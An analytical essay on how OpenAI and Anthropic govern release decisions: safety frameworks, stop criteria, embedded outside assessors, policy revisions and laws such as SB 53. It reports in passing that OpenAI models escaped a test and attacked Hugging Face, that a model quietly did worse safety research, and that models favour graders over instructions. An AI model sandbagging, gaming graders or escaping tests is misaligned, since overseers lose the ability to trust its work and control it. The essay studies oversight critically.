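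Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for public releases, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

The committee can use that authority only if it hears about a problem in time. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that employees had decided how to test the models, whether to supervise them and how soon to resume afterwards. It argues that OpenAI's restructuring agreements left these kinds of decisions under the full control of its nonprofit parent. The September guidelines should help, because they let the committee see safety cases and give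 auditors enough access to check them.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months earlier to say that the newest models weren't being monitored properly during testing. Executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule. Unlike the Challenger engineers' objections, these warnings reached the top executives, but those executives would also have to explain a delay.

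That pressure could grow because both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for expected stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's guidelines are meant to counter it by making the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and including safety in performance reviews. This will work only if a leader who delays a run for good reasons gets as good a review as one who finishes on time.

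Dissent also depends on whether people feel safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny any wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, because conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

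The public statements don't settle who is right about the dismissals. Even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know which rule their colleagues broke. The three ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They tell the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

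The Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The extra approval is sensible because any company can argue that its rivals' models are just as dangerous, and if they all do, none of them will stop a release.

Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Trust can decide that the public version leaves out too much. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

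These reviews may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have approved the plans more than a month before the comments arrive. The policy mentions a possible future rule requiring reviewers to finish before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

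Anthropic does more to let objections bypass the people in charge. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and at least one Board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the two people who decide whether a model is safe enough also propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves those changes after consulting the Trust.

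### Compared with a trial's monitoring committee

A data monitoring committee, which reviews results during a clinical trial, can usually only recommend stopping it. The bodies that oversee AI companies often have more formal power but less independence or less access to the evidence.

| Who reviews | Stake in going ahead | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial's data monitoring committee | None beyond a fee | Interim results hidden from the sponsor | Recommend stopping |
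| OpenAI's senior reviewers | They lead its research and safety work | The safety case and the dissent report | Veto a training run |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members help govern the organisation | Safety cases and some outside findings | Delay a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They work for the company | The full report and internal criticism | Decide |
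| Anthropic's Board and Trust | Directors are responsible for the business; trustees have no financial stake | The full report and internal criticism | Withhold approval if marginal risk is central |

A drug company finds it hard to ignore its monitoring committee, partly because the company hasn't seen the results and can't argue about what they mean. An AI company has all its test results and decides which ones outsiders see. Its engineers need results to repair the model, so the company can't keep all of them from its own staff. But it could let an outside group keep a set of test prompts secret, run them once on the final version, and report the results to the board and the release team at the same time. The release team then couldn't tailor the model to the prompts or decide which results to pass on.

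The members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee lose nothing if the trial stops. An AI company could pay outside reviewers a fixed fee in advance and appoint them for several years, so that they couldn't lose the next contract over a critical report.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both companies brought outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what the six METR staff publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details,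 according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These removals can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

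Even so, METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was accelerating its research. In August, the company had publicly stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

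The difference matters because a doubling of the pace of AI progress is part of Anthropic's test for automated AI research, and meeting that test can make an outside review compulsory. The test has other conditions, so an estimate of 1.97 does not show that Anthropic was about to meet it. But when an estimate is this close to 2, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether the pace has doubled.

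OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would also get employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes narrower access for four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to control them.

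*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

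Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for the fourth assessor, which will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include any model still awaiting a decision on release. The public would therefore learn of a problem with such a model only after its release, if at all. But the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. An assessor who finds a serious danger before release could prevent harm by persuading the committee to delay it.

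Critics think the assessors' access is too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the kind of person who tried to warn executives about monitoring. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing good assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

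Experts generally favour this kind of scrutiny. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists about four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it. For protecting whistleblowers the range was 66 to 75 percent, and for governance measures, such as risk committees and requiring several people to authorise a decision, it was 59 to 79 percent. The survey assumed that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators, whereas the assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and the companies set most of the terms.

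### When AI models do the reviewing

An AI model could read far more logs than any human reviewer and write a dissent report within minutes. It also has no job to lose. But a company can't assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A company that relied on such a model for a dissent report might wrongly think its safety case had survived a serious challenge.

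An AI reviewer could also write what it expects will earn a good grade. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. If the people grading a review hope to approve the release, such a model might review the safety case too leniently.

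A half-hearted review would be hard to notice, because it produces a short list of problems, as does a careful review of a sound safety case. Suppose half of all safety cases have a serious flaw and the model reviewing them normally finds 80 percent of these flaws. A clean review then lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If the model's success rate fell to 50 percent without anyone noticing, the chance of a flaw after a clean review would be 33 percent, twice what the company believes.

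The company can measure how often reviewers find flaws by planting known flaws in some safety cases, although a capable model may recognise them as a test. It can also have a person and a model review the same case separately. If the person finds 12 flaws, the model finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, they have found 16 different flaws. The person found 6 of the model's 10 flaws, or 60 percent. If the person's 12 flaws are also 60 percent of all the flaws, there are about 20, so about 4 remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of flaw.

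Anthropic's policy anticipates that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence, including evidence about their own successors. It therefore recommends that developers carefully examine whether key evidence is suspect. OpenAI's guidelines call for unalterable records of what models do in training, testing and internal use, which human investigators could check.

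A company can still benefit from an AI reviewer if it uses the review only as a stop criterion. An objection from the model should delay the release until a person has investigated it, but the model's approval should never replace a person's.

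## Stop conditions in AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, around stop criteria, which Anthropic (2026) calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company needed stricter safeguards before going further. GovAI recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

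People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, because it places little burden on a company until a model triggers it. But the company has to judge both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose it recognises a crossed threshold 80 percent of the time and inadequate safeguards 80 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will stop in only 64 percent of the cases where it should.

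Anthropic says its first policies changed what its staff worked on. To meet the standard for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, they developed filters that screen questions and answers, and the company activated the full standard in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

### Three frameworks and one checklist

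The table applies five parts of the earlier checklist for stop criteria to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.4 seems to have remained in force until at least mid-November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than the company's August Risk Report.

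| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable state | Dangerous abilities, and the pace of AI progress | Dangerous abilities, and the pace of AI progress | Dangerous abilities, with tests meant to give early warning |
| Threshold | Mostly verbal; for automated research, twice the normal pace | Mostly verbal; for self-improvement, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Mostly verbal |
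| Action | Keep current weapons safeguards, carry out planned safety work and report; delay only in certain competitive situations | Withhold a "High" model until safeguards are sufficient; at "Critical", also protect it during development | Withhold the model until the company accepts a safety case |
| Who acts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | A company governance body |
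| Rule for revision | Board approves changes after consulting the Trust | Leaders may lower safeguards after a rival's release, on stated conditions | Periodic review |

All three companies name someone who decides, but their thresholds are vague. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two honest reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether either phrase applies. A company can fix this by tying each phrase to a specific test before it trains a model, as in the earlier criterion with 20 weapons tasks and 300 hours of attacks.

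The frameworks differ more in the actions they require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make a release conditional on safeguards that they themselves judge adequate. For "Critical" models, OpenAI's April 2025 text also calls for halting development until the company has specified which safeguards would be adequate. This is a real stop criterion, although OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard. The criterion is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

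Anthropic still promises to keep its weapons safeguards at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. For more advanced abilities, its policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. For automated research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour, all of which it could do without delaying a model.

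### How Anthropic changed its criteria

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and given reasons for most of the changes. The table lists the changes that matter most for its stop criteria.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced preset tests and a safety buffer with a general argument that a model is far from the threshold | Preset tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and nobody could calculate the right buffer |
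| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the likelier danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | A lone pause could make the world less safe, and some safeguards need collective action |
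| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" refers to progress in AI abilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | The new wording fits the danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself |

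The buffer in version 1 was measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that a model that passed them would still be safe with six times as much effective compute. Staff had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that passed would have a 1.5-fold margin (6/4) when the next tests fell due.

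Anthropic did not fully apply this rule. In October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, had finished a round of tests three days late, and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

Anthropic had a good reason to drop a buffer it could not measure. But version 2 replaced the number with "informal estimates" of how much a model's abilities would grow, and people who are less sure where a danger begins should usually leave more room. Anthropic could have kept a cruder, larger buffer until its measurements improved.

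Version 2 was stronger in another respect, because Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and inconclusive evidence counted against the model. This put the burden of proof where the Challenger commission thought it belonged. When Anthropic later could not rule out that its models had crossed a threshold, it added the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Version 2 also turned one stop criterion into a tripwire. If a model showed signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare faster, but higher safety standards would no longer be required automatically.

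### Changes made close to the threshold

Under the test suggested in an earlier section, a company can justify an exception only with information that was unavailable when it wrote the criterion. The change to the buffer passes, because Anthropic discovered by trying that it could not predict abilities precisely. The other changes are harder to defend this way.

Anthropic published version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard, on 14 May 2025 and activated that standard on 22 May. The company may well have been right that insiders were a minor part of the danger. Its threat model involved many people misusing an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. But that argument did not rest on anything the company had recently discovered, and Anthropic made it only eight days before the standard applied.

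Version 3.0 also came when a model was near a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole set of thresholds. The timing does not prove a motive. Anthropic had already committed to publishing a report on sabotage risks for each more capable model, without waiting for a clear answer on whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the new policy has a separate threshold for sabotage.

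Some revisions made the policy stricter, and others made it stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the amount of damage needed to meet the threshold, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, but raised the ability a model must have, from significantly helping a team of experts to replacing one of a few hundred leading specialists. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "revises our threshold" alone whether a given model is now more or less likely to cross it.

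### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of a criterion that a company keeps refining until it is met. Version 3.0 of its safety framework set the threshold at the point where a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do. Researchers who get twice as much done may not double that progress, because their experiments also need computing power.

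By version 3.4, the company would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected progress twice as fast as both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. The second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

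A made-up example shows the effect of requiring both comparisons. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI did much research was a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. Chips then become scarce, and people working alone would achieve only a threefold increase per year, but with help from AI they achieve a ninefold increase. That is two years of progress at the pace of people working alone (3 × 3 = 9), but it only matches the old record. Under version 3.4, the threshold has not been met, and doubling the record would take an 81-fold increase in one year.

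Anthropic explains that progress in such a case might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. This reasoning is consistent, but it leaves out a danger that does not depend on speed. If AI does half the work, people may understand much less about how the next model was made, even if progress continues at its usual pace.

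Anthropic met the threshold despite the rewording. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build next. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true because the filing concerned the company's research as a whole rather than a single model. Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for proof, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

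However, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more reports. Outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic had METR remove its predictions about future models from a public assessment. It is also unclear whether the outside review described earlier is now required. That depends on whether a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects from future models, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable.

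### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic ended its promise to pause mainly because it believes the danger comes from the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

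Pausing alone reduces the total risk if a company's own models add more risk than its absence would add to everyone else's. Suppose Anthropic adds 0.5 percentage points of risk and its rivals add 3. If the rivals' risk rose to 4 points during a pause, the total would rise from 3.5 to 4, and Anthropic would be right not to pause. But a company reaches a stop criterion when its own model looks unusually dangerous. If Anthropic's model added 2 points, pausing would reduce the total from 5 to 4, even with the same increase in the rivals' risk. The case against pausing alone is therefore weakest when a good stop criterion would be met.

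The size of d depends partly on how much influence a company loses by falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he believes that responsible companies start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others.

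The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing to build the most capable models, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too, and that its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". This establishes that d is smaller than Anthropic's argument suggests, because a company that paused for a few months would keep some of its influence. A pause might still not reduce the total risk, which also depends on what the rivals did next.

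Many critics agree that one company cannot solve the problem alone but draw a different conclusion. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, proposed an international agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating such an agreement. If that failed, Lifland would continue AI research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

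These proposals show that a collective problem is not in itself a reason to give up a promise. A company could keep its promise to pause while campaigning for an agreement that would bind everyone else. The proposals do not show that governments would sign such an agreement, and Anthropic points out that governments have acted slowly on AI safety and put more weight on growth and competition.

### Whether detailed rules are too rigid

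Anthropic also argues that detailed rules written years ahead turn out to be wrong. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to resolve the uncertainty, but by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are already available. It also cites RAND research that found that a security standard able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

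This is convincing evidence that a company has to be able to change its tests and lists of safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it should change what it does when a model fails a test or the result is inconclusive. Anthropic could have rewritten every test and still promised not to deploy a model until it had a strong argument that the risk was low. GovAI's account separates the promise to pause from the details of the safety levels. Anthropic gave up both in the same revision, although only the details had proved too rigid.

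Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, because few people outside the company would have noticed. When a company openly backs away from a promise, employees, customers and lawmakers at least know they can no longer rely on it.

The policy's history also supports the critics' main complaint, that a criterion does not bind a company that can revise it as the threshold approaches. Anthropic has always been able to do this, though that doesn't show that each revision was wrong. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. A simple improvement would be to let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay looser ones by six months, or apply the looser ones only to models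 whose training has not begun. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it could not loosen a rule to release a model that was about to fail it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In place of the promise to pause, an appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could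 copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The omission follows from Anthropic's argument, because Anthropic thinks a lone pause would do the most harm in such a race. Commercial pressure is also greatest in that situation. Outside the listed situations, the company commits only to "strongly consider" pausing.

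The standard of evidence also matters, because a company rarely has clear evidence about how close its competitors are. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret. If the evidence is mixed, neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. It could reverse the default by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was close behind.

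OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a firmer requirement but lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

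Requiring a public announcement makes this exception harder to abuse than if it relied on a private judgement about competitors. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but lets it lower its safeguards most of the way to a rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 99 percent of attacks and a rival's would stop 50 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to 60 percent and meet the condition. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent such a change, and OpenAI itself decides whether the change stays within that limit.

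Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 2 of Anthropic's framework already had a footnote allowing the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore foreseen competition, and version 3.0 turned the exception into the general rule.

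If every company waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful before stopping, all of them may go ahead even though each would have preferred that they all stop. Outside assessors could confirm to each company what safeguards its competitors have. A company could also publish exactly which precautions it would match, so that its rivals know what they would gain by being more careful.

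### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In late November 2026, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a stop criterion that depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

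Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period. After a company builds a model with significantly greater abilities, the law would bar it from using that model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building successive generations of AI without people understanding what is happening. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

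A waiting period does well on the checklist because nobody has to decide whether a model is safe. An auditor could check when the company finished the model and when it first used the model for research. The main uncertainty is what counts as "significantly greater". A company could release ten small improvements and claim that none of them was significant, so the rule should compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the one before it.

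Lifland welcomes the idea but considers the period too short. In a model built by Lifland's group, a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain, and the longer wait would cause these delays only if it applied to every incremental improvement.

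Those weeks will make the next model safer only if the company uses them. Otherwise the same model would start the same work a little later. The company could have outsiders test the new model or examine its behaviour on research tasks, and it could write down beforehand which results would extend the wait.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland doubts that this is the best approach for now and prefers limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than judge a safety case, though a limit would hold back safe research as well as dangerous research.

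### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards. Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair of these two principles, because neither includes a number, a date or anyone with the power to enforce it.

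A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had been more specific, proposing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions.

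Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Developers would commit to not crossing an agreed limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Such a commitment has the form of a stop criterion, because it specifies a state that companies can measure and a condition for continuing. It could also guard against dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which ability thresholds cannot do.

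However, the scores are hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two companies' models predict text equally well, with an average score of 1.2 per word. If one company uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.75. A limit of 0.8 would stop only the second company, whose score is below it. Developers could fix this by scoring their models on the same text and dividing by its number of characters instead of tokens.

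Perplexity also doesn't capture everything that makes a model dangerous, because reinforcement learning, better tools and a larger computing budget can all make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. To account for this, Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. A company close to this limit would also want a bad score, unlike on a normal benchmark, so an outside evaluator would have to run the measurement on the model that the company intends to use.

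### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a company to withhold a model that exceeds one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

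The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring stop criteria. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must define in advance how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and justify their choices. They may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

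The code therefore requires companies not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, though each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The requirement to define a tier in advance resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1. A regulator can at least ask why a company chose its tier and compare the answer with those of other companies.

Anthropic addresses these legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. To learn what the company is legally bound to do, it helps to read that framework as well as the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic can revise the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the framework, which California enforces. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could cover claims about a voluntary policy.

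If a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company choose what goes into it, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague thresholds. "We will assess whether the risk is significant" is much harder to break than "we will not launch if testers complete one of these 20 tasks". The EU's requirement that tiers be measurable works against this if the regulator rejects unmeasurable ones.

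## When AI companies held back or paused a model

A stop criterion matters only when a model comes close to meeting it. This has happened several times since May 2025, mostly at OpenAI.

| Case | What set it off | Written beforehand? | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a threshold | Yes | Nothing | No known delay |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Mainly a security incident | Apparently not | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
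| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out a threshold | Yes | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | 25 days until OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | An assumption in a safety case failed | Partly | Training and testing of the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on honesty and staying within instructions | Unclear | The release | OpenAI gave no new date |

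The companies' announcements don't name the people who made these decisions, though their policies leave such decisions to senior executives.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons enough to need ASL-3, but its policy required the stricter safeguards when this was in doubt. Anthropic blurred this requirement in its announcement by adding that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which made the safeguards sound optional.

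Anthropic went ahead with both releases. It released Claude Opus 4 with the new safeguards and, according to its documentation for both models, Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard. It could do this because it had started early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that staff began putting the safeguards in place when the company's newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. A stop criterion is much easier to obey if the company has already built what it needs to satisfy it.

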